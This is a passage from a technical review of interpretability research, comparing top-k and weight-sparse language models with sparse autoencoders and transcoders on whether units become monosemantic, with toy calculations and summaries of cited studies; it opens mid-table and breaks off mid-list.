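| 2 | 6.55 | 6.66 | 54 | 30 |
| 1 | 6.58 | 6.49 | 36 | 38 |

All the gated models had smaller circuits, and their perplexity was 13% to 22% higher. But the number of connections did not fall steadily as k decreased, so the differences between individual settings may be mostly noise. A model that does the task worse may also have more connections below the fixed threshold.

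Other measures also improved. An SAE trained on one of the layers used 4.0 to 5.5 features per token, compared with 7.2 for the ordinary model, and preserved the model's predictions at least as well. For the global model with k = 2, Ferrao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe every unit and predict its activity from the description. The average correlation between predicted and real activity rose from 0.41 to 0.46.

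Ferrao and colleagues removed the gates before testing, so zeros imposed by a top-k rule cannot have produced the small gain. The gain suggests that competition during training can change what units learn. A larger gain would have been surprising, because the model also had to predict text without the gates throughout training.

The paper's subtitle, "More Interpretability, Less Sparsity", refers to a rise in the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. The paper describes the norm as a measure of activations in one place and of weights in another. A higher L1 norm does not show that fewer values are zero. For example, (6, 0, 0, 0) is sparser than (1, 1, 1, 1) but has an L1 norm of 6 rather than 4. The finding is weaker than the subtitle suggests, because it shows only that the units became somewhat easier to describe while the total size of the activations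 or weights increased.

### Sparse weights with mild limits on activations

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied top-k mainly to the weights. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit then reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so it is harder to spread a concept over many coordinates. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at many points in the attention and MLP layers. The Sparse Transformer keeps far fewer, 0.1% of its MLP units.

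The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the loss at or below 0.15, replacing each removed part with its average activation. They measured the size of the remaining circuit by counting its nonzero weights. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

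Some circuits are simple enough to explain completely, such as the one for closing strings, which has nine connections. One MLP unit responds to both types of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit depends on the strength of an activation. It counts nested brackets by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The model did fail on such lists, as did dense models of similar capability. Predicting a new error is stronger evidence that researchers understand a circuit than finding a plausible pattern in a unit's activations.

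Most of the improvement seems to come from the sparse weights. When Gao and colleagues varied only the limit on activations, a moderate limit improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but a strict one made it worse. Sparser weights also concentrated the activity in the residual stream on fewer coordinates, so some activation sparsity develops without being imposed. According to Gao and colleagues, sparse weights allow more values to be active before those values become polysemantic.

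This is consistent with the results for the Sparse Transformer, because the two teams measured different things. A Sparse Transformer unit has 256 incoming and 256 outgoing weights, nearly all of which are presumably nonzero. If we count connections as Gao and colleagues do, a circuit of 12 such units can have up to 6,144, even if each unit can be described briefly. Strict top-k reduces the number of active units a reader must consider, while sparse weights make it easier to trace how units affect one another.

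However, Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, because current chips process scattered zeros inefficiently. They also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

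Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights in such models have a clear role. They removed one MLP weight at a time and found the tokens for which the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of all tokens, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

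In the strictest test, which used ten new samples of text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues passed. Drori trained a separate pair of models with the same architecture, and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed in the one with sparse weights, compared with 1.5% in the one with dense weights. The test doesn't distinguish weights with several roles from weights that hardly affect the loss. About a quarter of the sparse models' weights with a relatively large effect passed.

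## Does hard competition give one concept per unit, or concepts spread over sets of units?

Short descriptions fit the units of a top-k language model fairly well (see the previous section), but a unit may still have several meanings or matter only in combination with others. The top-k rule allows both one concept per unit and concepts spread over sets of units. Which one training produces depends mainly on how many features there are per unit and how many of them occur at the same time.

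### Why few winners favour specialised units

Suppose feature A should add the vector a to the residual stream and feature B should add the vector b, where a and b are perpendicular and have length 1. If one unit responds to both features by adding a multiple of a + b, it also adds an unwanted multiple of b when only A is present. The squared error in that case is at least 0.5, which the unit reaches by adding (a + b)/2. A second unit that adds (a − b)/2 would correct the error, because the two outputs sum to a.

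However, the second unit also has to win. In a dense layer, thousands of active units can make small corrections to each other's output. With eight winners, each correcting unit takes up one of the eight places. The layer can represent eight features at once if each has its own unit, but only four if each needs a pair.

The corrected output is already a small combinatorial code, because both units mix A and B and only the two together represent A. A third unit that adds half of b − a would pair with the first to represent B. If a token has only three features, eight places are enough to give each feature a pair of units. The argument for specialisation therefore depends on places being scarce.

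### How many features could sets of winners represent?

There are C(N, k) ways to choose k winners from N units. With six units and k = 2, there are 15 possible sets, and each unit belongs to five of them. With 8,192 units and k = 8, as in the Sparse Transformer, there are about 5 × 10²⁶ sets, and each unit belongs to one in 1,024 of them. But the model was trained on only 4.9 billion tokens, so fewer than one in 10¹⁷ of these sets can have occurred during training. The count is an upper limit and does not measure how many features the model represents.

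Representing each feature by a pair of units gives a more realistic estimate of the capacity. The 8,192 units form 33.6 million pairs. If 100,000 features are each assigned a random pair, the average unit belongs to about 24 features. When four features occur on a token, their eight units form 28 pairs, of which 24 are accidental. Each accidental pair has a 0.3% chance of belonging to some other feature, so about 7% of such tokens would appear to have a feature that is absent. The layer could distinguish 12 times as many features as it has units, with few mistakes, but it would represent only four at a time instead of eight.

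### What a linear readout can do with a set

A linear readout is a weighted sum of the units' activations, and the output matrix of an MLP layer computes many such sums. In the earlier example with six units and k = 2, if every winner outputs 1, a readout can detect units 1 and 2 winning together by giving these two units a weight of 1 and the others 0. That pair then scores 2, the eight pairs that share one unit with it score 1, and the remaining six score 0, so a threshold of 1.5 isolates the pair.

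The model can also predict a different token for each of the 15 pairs by computing one such score per token. If it multiplies the scores by 5 before the softmax, the right token gets a probability of 95%, and a larger multiplier brings this closer to 100%. The relative margin between the right set and its nearest rivals shrinks as sets grow. With eight winners, the right set scores 8 and its nearest rivals score 7.

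But a linear readout cannot detect every group of sets. Suppose a feature is present when the winners are units 1 and 2 or units 3 and 4, and absent when they are units 1 and 3 or units 2 and 4. The scores of the first two pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄, and so do the scores of the other two. If the first two scores were above a threshold and the other two below it, these sums could not be equal. Detecting this feature takes another nonlinear layer, as XOR does.

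### One winner can still have two meanings

A simple calculation shows why a unit can have several meanings even with k = 1. Suppose that two equally common features each predict a different token out of V, and that only one unit is free for them. If the unit responds to both and gives each token a probability of one half, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If it responds only to the first feature, and the model guesses uniformly on the second, the average loss is

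(0 + ln V) / 2

The dedicated unit gives a loss of 1.15 when V = 10 and 5.41 when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Sharing the unit gives a lower loss whenever V is greater than 4.

The uniform guess exaggerates the difference, because a model can learn what usually follows when the unit is silent. Bricken and colleagues account for this in a toy example. Four equally common features each predict their own token, and the model has one on/off unit. If the unit responds to one feature, the model has to split its prediction among three tokens whenever the unit is off, and its loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit responds to two features, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is 0.69. Sharing still gives a lower loss, but by a smaller margin. With only two features, a dedicated unit would bring the loss to zero, so this incentive exists only if there are more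 features than the layer can tell apart.

How common the features are also matters. If one of the four features occurs on 70% of inputs and the other three on 10% each, the loss is 0.33 when the unit responds only to the common feature and 0.44 when it also responds to a rare one. Under cross-entropy loss, we should therefore expect common features to get their own units and rare ones to share units.

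If k rises to 2, the model can avoid the ambiguity by using pairs. The table gives the losses for 15 equally common features, one per input, in a layer of six units that are on or off:

| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| One winner, five units with one feature each, the sixth with the other ten | 1.54 |
| One winner, two or three features per unit | 0.94 |
| Two winners, one pair per feature | close to 0 |

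This is the best case for combinations, because each input has only one feature and two places to represent it. If every input had two or more features, the two places could not hold a separate pair for each feature.

The toy example helps explain the polysemantic units that Bricken and colleagues found with one winner, and why they gave up on making language models fully monosemantic through their architecture. Their argument assumes a fixed number of units, too few for the features, and does not establish how many units would still mix features in a much wider layer. It also assumes that units are either on or off, whereas top-k passes on a value. If a unit outputs 1 for one feature and 3 for another, later layers can tell them apart, although the unit still has two meanings.

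### Why the loss function matters

Under squared error, the incentive to share a unit disappears in the simplest case. Suppose the network should output (1, 0) for one feature and (0, 1) for the other. A shared unit outputs (½, ½) for both, with an error of ½ each time. A dedicated unit has an error of 0 on its own feature and 1 on the other, for which the network outputs (0, 0), so its average error is also ½.

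Bricken and colleagues make the same comparison in general terms and add that squared error can even favour monosemantic units, depending on how much each feature matters. This is one reason they expected SAEs, which minimise squared error, to succeed where sparse architectures had failed. But many experiments on monosemantic units also use squared error, so those results may be too optimistic for language models trained to predict text.

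Even squared error can reward a unit for mixing two features that often occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes polysemantic SAE units to such co-occurrence, combined with the need to reconstruct the input accurately from few active units. In its theory, the effect depends on how often the features occur together, not on whether they are positively correlated.

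For example, a layer with two units and one winner has to reproduce its input, which is a + b on 30% of inputs, a alone on 35% and b alone on 35%. If one unit represents a and the other b, the network reproduces only one of the two features when the input is a + b, and the average squared error is 0.30. If one unit instead represents the direction of a + b and the other represents a, the network reproduces a + b and a exactly. It reconstructs b as half of a + b, with an error of 0.5, so the average falls to 0.175. Each feature occurs on 65% of inputs, so independent features would occur together on 42% of them. Combining a and b in one unit lowers the error even though they occur together on only 30%.

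One might call the merged unit monosemantic if the pair a + b counts as a single feature. Either way, a strict limit on winners favours merging features that the network would otherwise have to drop. The pressure to merge grows as k falls, the opposite of what the argument for specialisation predicts.

### Units that share features by chance

Features can also end up in the same unit when there are plenty of units for all of them. Lecomte and colleagues studied how this happens in *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report, and *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 paper. They trained an autoencoder with m units on inputs that each contain one of n features. A penalty on the size of the activations pushes the network to represent each feature with a single unit.

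Let w be the size of a feature's weight on one unit, and s the squared length of the vector of all its weights. Apart from interference between features, w changes at the rate

(1 − s) w − λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The growth is proportional to w, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. If 1 − s is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, weights above 0.1 grow and smaller ones shrink. The unit that happens to start with the largest weight therefore usually ends up representing the feature alone. Here the units compete for a feature over the course of training, whereas under top-k they compete on each input.

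Two features start with the same strongest unit with a probability of 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the unit. If the signs are opposite, the unit can represent one feature with positive values and the other with negative ones, and nothing pushes them apart. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared units is

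n² / 4m

Experiments with 256 features and layers of 256 to 4,096 units roughly confirmed this formula, which predicts 64 shared units in the narrowest layer and four in the widest. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 units.

No input in these experiments contained two features at once, so sharing a unit did no harm. A reader of the preliminary report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features often occurred together. The researchers agreed that the assumption of no co-occurrence matters, but considered it fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely co-occur. Two features also cannot share a unit by using opposite signs in a top-k layer with ReLU, because negative values never win, but they can if the layer selects by absolute value.

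Top-k layers amplify a chance advantage in their own way, because only the winning units learn. In the two-unit example used earlier to explain dead units, unit 1 took over both inputs although unit 2 was available for one of them. Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying the shared unit, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. They had not tested this remedy when they published the preliminary report, but it might work in top-k layers too.

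*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that polysemantic units are not enough evidence of superposition, because units can share features by chance. Stronger evidence would show that the features' directions overlap and that more features can be recovered than the layer has units.

### Making toy models monosemantic

If chance plays such a role, starting training from different weights may give clearer units without worsening the network's performance. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested this with 512 artificial features, of which about eight were present in each input. They compressed the features into 64 numbers with a random matrix and trained a network with one hidden layer to recover them. For each unit, they divided its activation on the feature that activates it most by the sum of its activations on all the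 features. They counted the unit as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

Networks with 1,024 ReLU units reached the same loss at different learning rates but had very different numbers of monosemantic units, which respond to only one feature. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic unit each, and five had two. At low rates, most units responded to many features.

The monosemantic units had negative biases, which act as a threshold and suppress weak responses caused by interference. When Jermyn and colleagues started all biases at around −1, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate. A penalty on the activations had a similar effect. Both methods encourage sparse activity, as top-k does, but let the number of active units vary with the input.

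Wider networks also had more monosemantic units. The loss stopped improving at about one unit per feature, but the number of monosemantic units kept rising beyond that width. Monosemantic networks had a slightly lower loss than polysemantic ones when there were more units than features, and a slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 units. This fits the view that polysemanticity is partly a response to having too few units.

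Even the most monosemantic networks had some polysemantic units: 33 with 32 inputs, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. These units responded to most features and together adjusted the network's confidence in its output. Jermyn and colleagues did not test top-k, but a layer with eight winners could not keep 65 such units active, so top-k would probably remove this mechanism or force the network to replace it.

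Some of the networks also used combinations of units. Where a feature had two monosemantic units, the two together distinguished a feature that was present from one that only seemed present because of interference. Each unit was easy to label, but a reader needed both to tell which case the network had detected.

### Squeezing a sparse layer into a narrower one

Korznikov and colleagues studied the effect of width on a layer trained on real text. They took the middle MLP layer of their Sparse Transformer, with 8,192 units and eight winners, and distilled it into a dense layer of 1,024 units. They trained the dense layer (the student) to minimise the squared difference between its output and that of the original layer (the teacher), not to predict text. The student's remaining error was 7.8% of the teacher's variance.

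To find which student units corresponded to each teacher unit, they averaged each student unit's activation over all inputs on which the teacher unit was active, then divided each average by the sum of the averages to get a share. About 20 student units accounted for 80% of a typical teacher unit's total share. Each student unit drew 80% of its own total from about 150 teacher units. For example, the four most influential teacher units for one student unit responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and predicted unrelated words.

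The difference between 20 and 150 follows largely from the teacher and student widths, although Korznikov and colleagues regard it as the expected sign of superposition. If 8,192 teacher units each connect to 20 student units, there are 163,840 connections, or an average of 160 for each of the 1,024 student units. The 20 is more informative, because an even spread would have required about 820 student units to reach 80%. Each teacher unit therefore corresponded to a fairly small set of student units, but not to any single one.

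The weights support this. A student unit's weight vectors resembled the weighted average of its teacher units' weight vectors, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Teacher units that often occurred together also had more similar patterns in the student, as the theory about co-occurring features predicts.

The experiment shows that a function which one layer computes with specialised units can be computed almost as well by a narrower layer of polysemantic ones. It does not tell us how much top-k contributes to specialisation, because the student differs from the teacher in two ways:

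| | 1,024 units | 8,192 units |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | The student | Not tested |
| Eight winners | Not tested | The teacher |

A dense student with 8,192 units would show whether width alone is enough to keep the units specialised. A student with 1,024 units and eight winners would show whether competition is enough without the extra width. If competition forces specialisation, that student should represent common features clearly and lose rare ones, so its error should be larger. If it learns sets instead, its units should remain mixed, and it would have about 3 × 10¹⁹ possible sets of eight units to use. The AutoInterp comparison in the last section changed only top-k at 8,192 units, but it measured how well descriptions fit, not how many features each unit mixed.

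### Specialised units without competition

Recent work has found specialised units in ordinary MLPs, so top-k is not the only way to get them. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* trained networks with 4,096 units on artificial data from 25 clusters, where a different property of the input determines the correct output in each cluster. A unit counted as specialised if its weights lined up closely with the properties relevant to one cluster. The last column adds the 50% energy threshold described in the first section:

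| Activation function | Active units | Specialised | Specialised and monosemantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 41% |

The percentages are of active units, those that together account for 99.9% of the units' importance. Random weights would produce almost no specialised units. Still, in every case more than half the active units failed at least one of the two tests, even though the networks had far more units than clusters. The test for monosemanticity is much more lenient than the one used by Jermyn and colleagues. The networks were trained with squared error.

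In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the MLP units that make Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are". About 100 units were enough to control the choice. When they kept a circuit of about 200 units and set all other MLP units to their average values, the model's preference was almost fully preserved. When they set the circuit's units to their average values instead, the preference almost disappeared. Circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP layers' output, which have no nonlinearity of their own, were about 100 times larger.

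This shows that single units are useful coordinates even in a dense model, but not that each has one meaning. A unit that helps with verb agreement may do something else in other texts. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state in which a city lies. Arora and colleagues found small sets of units that represent steps such as going from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering the activations of those units. This is closer to concepts spread over small sets of units than to one concept per unit.

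Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how easily one can tell apart the texts that activate different units in Gemma 3 4B, treating the positive and negative values of each unit as two separate units. The units did about as well as transcoder features at the strongest activations, but noticeably worse over the full range, where the texts that activated one unit fell into several coherent groups. Ordinary units therefore often have one main meaning at strong activations and other meanings at weaker ones.

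A test of 1,500 particular two-word phrases also showed a limit to specialisation. The selected unit almost never had its strongest activation on the phrase itself, whereas the transcoder's features did for about 76% of the phrases. In a larger Gemma 4 model, which has many more units because it uses a mixture of experts, the selected unit did so for 20%. More units seem to allow for rarer features, much as in the toy models.

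These results make it unlikely that hard competition always gives one concept per unit or always spreads concepts over sets of units. Wide layers with sparse features can develop specialised units without top-k, and top-k does not remove the reasons for features to share units. Competition probably strengthens specialisation when there are enough units and each token has about as many features as there are winners. If features greatly outnumber units, rare features have to share units or be represented by combinations of units.

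### How to tell the two codes apart

Tests that use only strong activations cannot distinguish specialised units from units that represent concepts in sets, because small activations can hide other features, as they did in SoLU. A better test samples each unit's activations at all strengths, including those barely strong enough to survive the competition. A specialised unit should respond to the same concept at every strength. A unit that belongs to several sets may respond to one feature strongly and to others weakly, or to several at equal strength.

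Such a test must also define carefully what counts as a different meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a unit in GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In a set of film reviews, the overlap between the two classes was more than 60%. Two random selections of 30% would share 30% of their units by chance. Both classes are also about films, so many of the shared units may represent a single feature that occurs in both. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns of a similar error with words. A unit that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may just detect the word.

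Ablation, which removes units and measures the effect, can test whether a feature depends on one unit or on several. In the pair code with six units, the right token has a probability of 95% when both of its units are active. Switching off either one leaves five tokens tied for first place and lowers the probability to 20%, so neither unit is enough by itself. A specialised unit would preserve the prediction on its own, and so would each of two redundant copies. Researchers should also test units by leaving only one active at a time, because removal alone cannot distinguish a missing half of a pair from a unit with several separate meanings.

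To test a unit in a top-k layer by removing it, researchers must keep the other winners fixed. If they remove the unit before the selection, the next strongest unit takes its place, and the test measures the effect of both changes.

A third test is to predict known features from the list of winners with three classifiers. The first uses only the best single unit for a feature, the second uses all the winning units, and the third also uses which pairs of units won together. If the first does as well as the others, the feature has its own unit. If the second does much better than the first, the feature is spread over several units and a linear readout can use it. An advantage for the third would suggest combinations that only a later nonlinear layer could read.

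A classifier may also recover information that the network never uses, or that a unit carries only incidentally. In the test with two-word phrases, units scored an average of 0.988 out of 1 for separating texts with the phrase from texts without it, even though hardly any responded most strongly to the phrase. Ablating the units that the classifier relies on would show whether the network relies on them too.

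## Is it better to train sparsity in, or to extract features afterwards?

If such tests show that most of a model's units are polysemantic, researchers can train a new model with sparser units, or keep the model and extract features from it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder. They can also apply top-k to the units of the finished model, which takes less compute.

### The same formula as a definition and as an approximation

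Let x be the input of an MLP layer and y its output. Without the biases, a top-k layer, a transcoder and an SAE trained on the layer's output have almost the same formula:

| | Formula |
|---|---|
| Top-k layer | y = W_out TopK(W_in x) |
| Transcoder | ŷ = V_out TopK(V_in x) |
| SAE | ŷ = W_dec TopK(W_enc y) |

A top-k layer computes the formula exactly. The transcoder and the SAE approximate a layer that works differently, leaving an error e = y − ŷ. Later layers of the model receive y, so an explanation based on extracted features misses whatever e contributes.

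This error is often large. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested published SAEs and transcoders on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. In the middle layer, the SAE accounted for 70% of the variance in the output and the transcoder for 64%.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, measured how such errors affect DINOv2, a vision model. They replaced one layer's activations with reconstructions from seven types of SAE. With six of them, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 84.3% to between 77.6% and 82.9%. The seventh preserved accuracy, but the images that most strongly activated each of its features had less in common than those for the model's original units.

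A top-k model has no reconstruction error because the units being interpreted are the ones the model computes with. Those units can still be polysemantic, and the model usually predicts text less well than a dense model of the same size.

### A test with known units

In an ordinary model, nobody can check extracted features against the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues used the middle MLP layer of their Sparse Transformer, where the right answer is known. The layer's output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors, the columns of W_out. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on this layer, both with 8,192 features and k = 8. For each true vector v_i, they found the most similar learned vector r_j and averaged the similarities over all N units:

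recovery = (1/N) Σ_i max_j cos(v_i, r_j)

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Error, as a share of the output's variance | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Recovery of the true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |

Perfect recovery would score 1. A set of 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24, because with so many candidates in 256 dimensions, one is usually fairly close. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and 0.465 to 62 degrees.

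The transcoder did better than the SAE although its task is harder, because it has to compute y from x, while the SAE reconstructs y from y itself. Korznikov and colleagues think the transcoder did better because of this harder task, which requires matching how the layer responds to its input and so rules out directions that are merely convenient for reconstructing the output. The transcoder also did better with k = 4, with k = 16 and with two other forms of sparsity. The SAE's recovery stayed below 0.47 in all of these tests.

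Both results are low for such favourable conditions. The transcoder had the same width and the same k as the layer, so it could have copied the layer exactly. The trained transcoder was not an exact copy, although it left only 1% of the variance unexplained. A small reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the extracted features are the model's own parts.

Learned directions can reproduce a layer's output accurately without matching the vectors its units add. Suppose one unit adds (1, 0) to the output and another adds (0, 1), and the two always win together with equal strength. A single learned direction, (0.71, 0.71), reproduces their sum perfectly, but its cosine with each of the true vectors is only 0.71. It also uses one of the eight places instead of two, which frees a place to reduce the error elsewhere.

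The transcoder could have produced this average by finding every vector approximately, or by finding about 60% of them exactly and matching the others only by chance. The test also covers only one layer of a very small model. Recovery is probably harder in ordinary models, where researchers don't know how many features there are or how many are active at once.

If researchers can't find a feature in an SAE, the model may not represent it, or the SAE may have failed to recover it. Rare features are easy to miss because leaving one out adds little to the average squared error. For a feature of strength 1 that occurs on one token in 100,000, the increase is only 0.00001. In a top-k model, researchers can at least examine every unit, but they may still miss a feature that is spread over several units.

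### Random models and random seeds

High scores for automatic descriptions do not prove that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, both before and after replacing those weights with random numbers. A language model described each feature and judged, from the description alone, whether highlighted tokens in a text activated it.

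For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but the trained version had a clearer advantage in smaller models. In a control test, each token received a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

Even in a random network, an SAE can find features for single tokens, which are easy to describe. This is possible because a given token usually starts from the same vector, and later layers do not erase all the differences between tokens. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models responded to fewer different tokens than those from trained models. Features became less tied to particular tokens in the later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random models.

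Scores for a model's own units also need a random-weights baseline. In Gemma-2-2B, Ye and colleagues measured an average description score of 0.71 for ordinary units and 0.68 for units in a layer with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues compared their Sparse Transformer with trained dense models but gave no score for an untrained top-k model, so it is unclear how much of the Sparse Transformer's high score comes from learning.

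Another problem is that the features depend on the random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds have mostly different features. They repeated this test with transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as shared if its incoming and outgoing directions both had a cosine above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run:

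| Features in the transcoder | Shared between seeds | Share of all features | Shared features that match a single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder 32 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of shared features. At the largest width, that number was only slightly higher than 20,480, which is the number of units in the original layer if we count positive and negative values separately.

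The training method explains part of this. In the top-k transcoders, features that did not match a single unit often stayed close to their random starting weights, so they could hardly match between two runs with different starts. With JumpReLU, another activation function, most of the features that were still active had moved far from their starting weights, and many features that did not match a single unit also recurred between runs.

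Two transcoders for the same layer are supposed to describe the same thing, so if their features differ, at most one set can be a complete list of the layer's parts. Two top-k language models trained from different seeds would probably also have different units, but each model's units would be the real parts of that model.

### Why extract features at all?

SAEs and transcoders work on existing models without changing their weights, so the model under study keeps all its capabilities. Researchers can also choose the number of features freely. For example, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. If the width or k is a poor choice, researchers can train another SAE, whereas a top-k model would itself need retraining.

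Extra features are most useful for rare or specific concepts. Transcoder features recognised many two-word phrases for which Gemma had no dedicated unit. This result also depends on the transcoder's training. For Qwen 3 4B, a plain top-k transcoder had a feature that activated most strongly on text containing the phrase for only 2.6% of the phrases tested. A Matryoshka transcoder, which trains smaller sets of features inside larger ones, reached 21.7%.

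Transcoders may also make combinations of units easier to interpret. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic units in layer 22 become active, and none of them stands for "red" alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that combine two to four units and respond to the colour more selectively. They call this evidence preliminary, but it is consistent with the model representing some concepts by sets of units.

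Ye and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen items of each kind by hand. The annotator, who was one of the researchers, did not know where each item came from:

| Source | Clear pattern found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary units | 14 of 50 |
| Units after top-k, k = 10 | 18 of 50 |
| SAE features | 15 of 50 |
| Transcoder features | 27 of 50 |

The transcoder's advantage came mostly from simple patterns such as particular words or punctuation. For broader concepts, the four sources were almost equal, at 8 to 11 each.

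Ye and colleagues found that 66% of the transcoder's features had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every unit's output direction. The transcoder may have separated mixed units into cleaner parts, or it may have produced features that the layer does not have. The researchers could not tell from their analysis which had happened, so it is unclear whether the model uses all of these features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski provide some evidence for the second. They compared the Jacobians of the MLP layer and the transcoder, the matrices of how much each output changes when an input changes slightly. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3. It was the same using only the transcoder features that matched single units, but only about 0.05 using all the other features. Most of those other features therefore seem to contribute little to how the layer responds to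 small changes. The test does not cover larger changes, such as switching a feature off.

### Top-k on the units of a finished model

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether the original units could replace the transcoder. They kept only the strongest units for each token, typically 32 to 128, and set the others to zero. This alone worked badly, and in Gemma 3 4B the reconstruction error was larger than the variance of the layer's output. They then trained a linear map to correct the result:

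ŷ = W_recon y_k + b

where y_k is the output of the k remaining units. To measure agreement with the original model, they used KL divergence, which is zero if the two models give every possible next token the same probability. With the correction, the pruned units agreed better with the original model's predictions than transcoders did. Their reconstruction error was still much higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that transcoders spend some of their capacity on parts of the output that hardly affect the model's behaviour.

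The comparison somewhat favours the units, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to match the model's predictions but describe no such training for the transcoders. Briefly training the transcoders in the same way might narrow the gap. They also added a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output, which reduced the reconstruction error. The main text and the appendix differ on whether this was enough to match the transcoders.

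In all eight models tested, the best single unit did at least as well as the best single transcoder feature on 113 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text. But the tests with two-word phrases showed that a unit can separate two kinds of text without representing the difference between them. The same units also looked monosemantic only at their strongest activations.

Ye and colleagues kept only the ten strongest units in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which raised the average description score from 0.71 to 0.77, close to the SAE's 0.78. They changed no weights, so the gain came entirely from removing weaker activations. The same effect may explain part of the Sparse Transformer's advantage over dense models. However, the ten units accounted for only 16% of the output's variance, so the description left out most of what the layer passes on.

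Arora and colleagues give two reasons why units had looked so much worse than SAE features in earlier studies of circuits. Those studies used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as units, which gives much larger circuits. They also often estimated each unit's importance with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients at several points between two inputs and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which takes a single gradient through a simplified, linear version of the model. With RelP, circuits of SAE features for verb agreement were no smaller than the circuits of units described earlier. The SAE circuits could also include the reconstruction error, which nobody can interpret. The test used only four simple sentence patterns.

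In later layers, looking at transcoder features instead of units often makes little difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders and found many features whose incoming and outgoing weights both closely matched those of a single unit. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these made up 6% of the transcoder's features in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. They were active so often that they accounted for 58% and 83% of all activations, respectively. Such features were rare in early layers.

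Extracted features also affect the model's behaviour. An earlier study had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 units in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching transcoder features, and removing their contributions reduced the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Pruning does not turn an ordinary model into a top-k model, because the original model still uses the weaker activations that pruning leaves out, and these may hold other features. But the remaining units are parts of the model itself, do not depend on an extractor's random seed, and can be found without training.

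### Splitting units without an error

Some methods combine units with extracted features. Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's incoming weights at the directions of the model's units instead of at random. After training, 92% of its features had a cosine above 0.5 with a unit's incoming direction, compared with 11% after a random start. Starting from the units also made training converge faster and left fewer dead features. However, features in this kind of transcoder tend to stay near their starting weights anyway, so the 92% does not show that these are the right features.

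DUNE splits each unit into several subunits that always add up to the original. It does not retrain the model. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the inputs on which the unit is most active.
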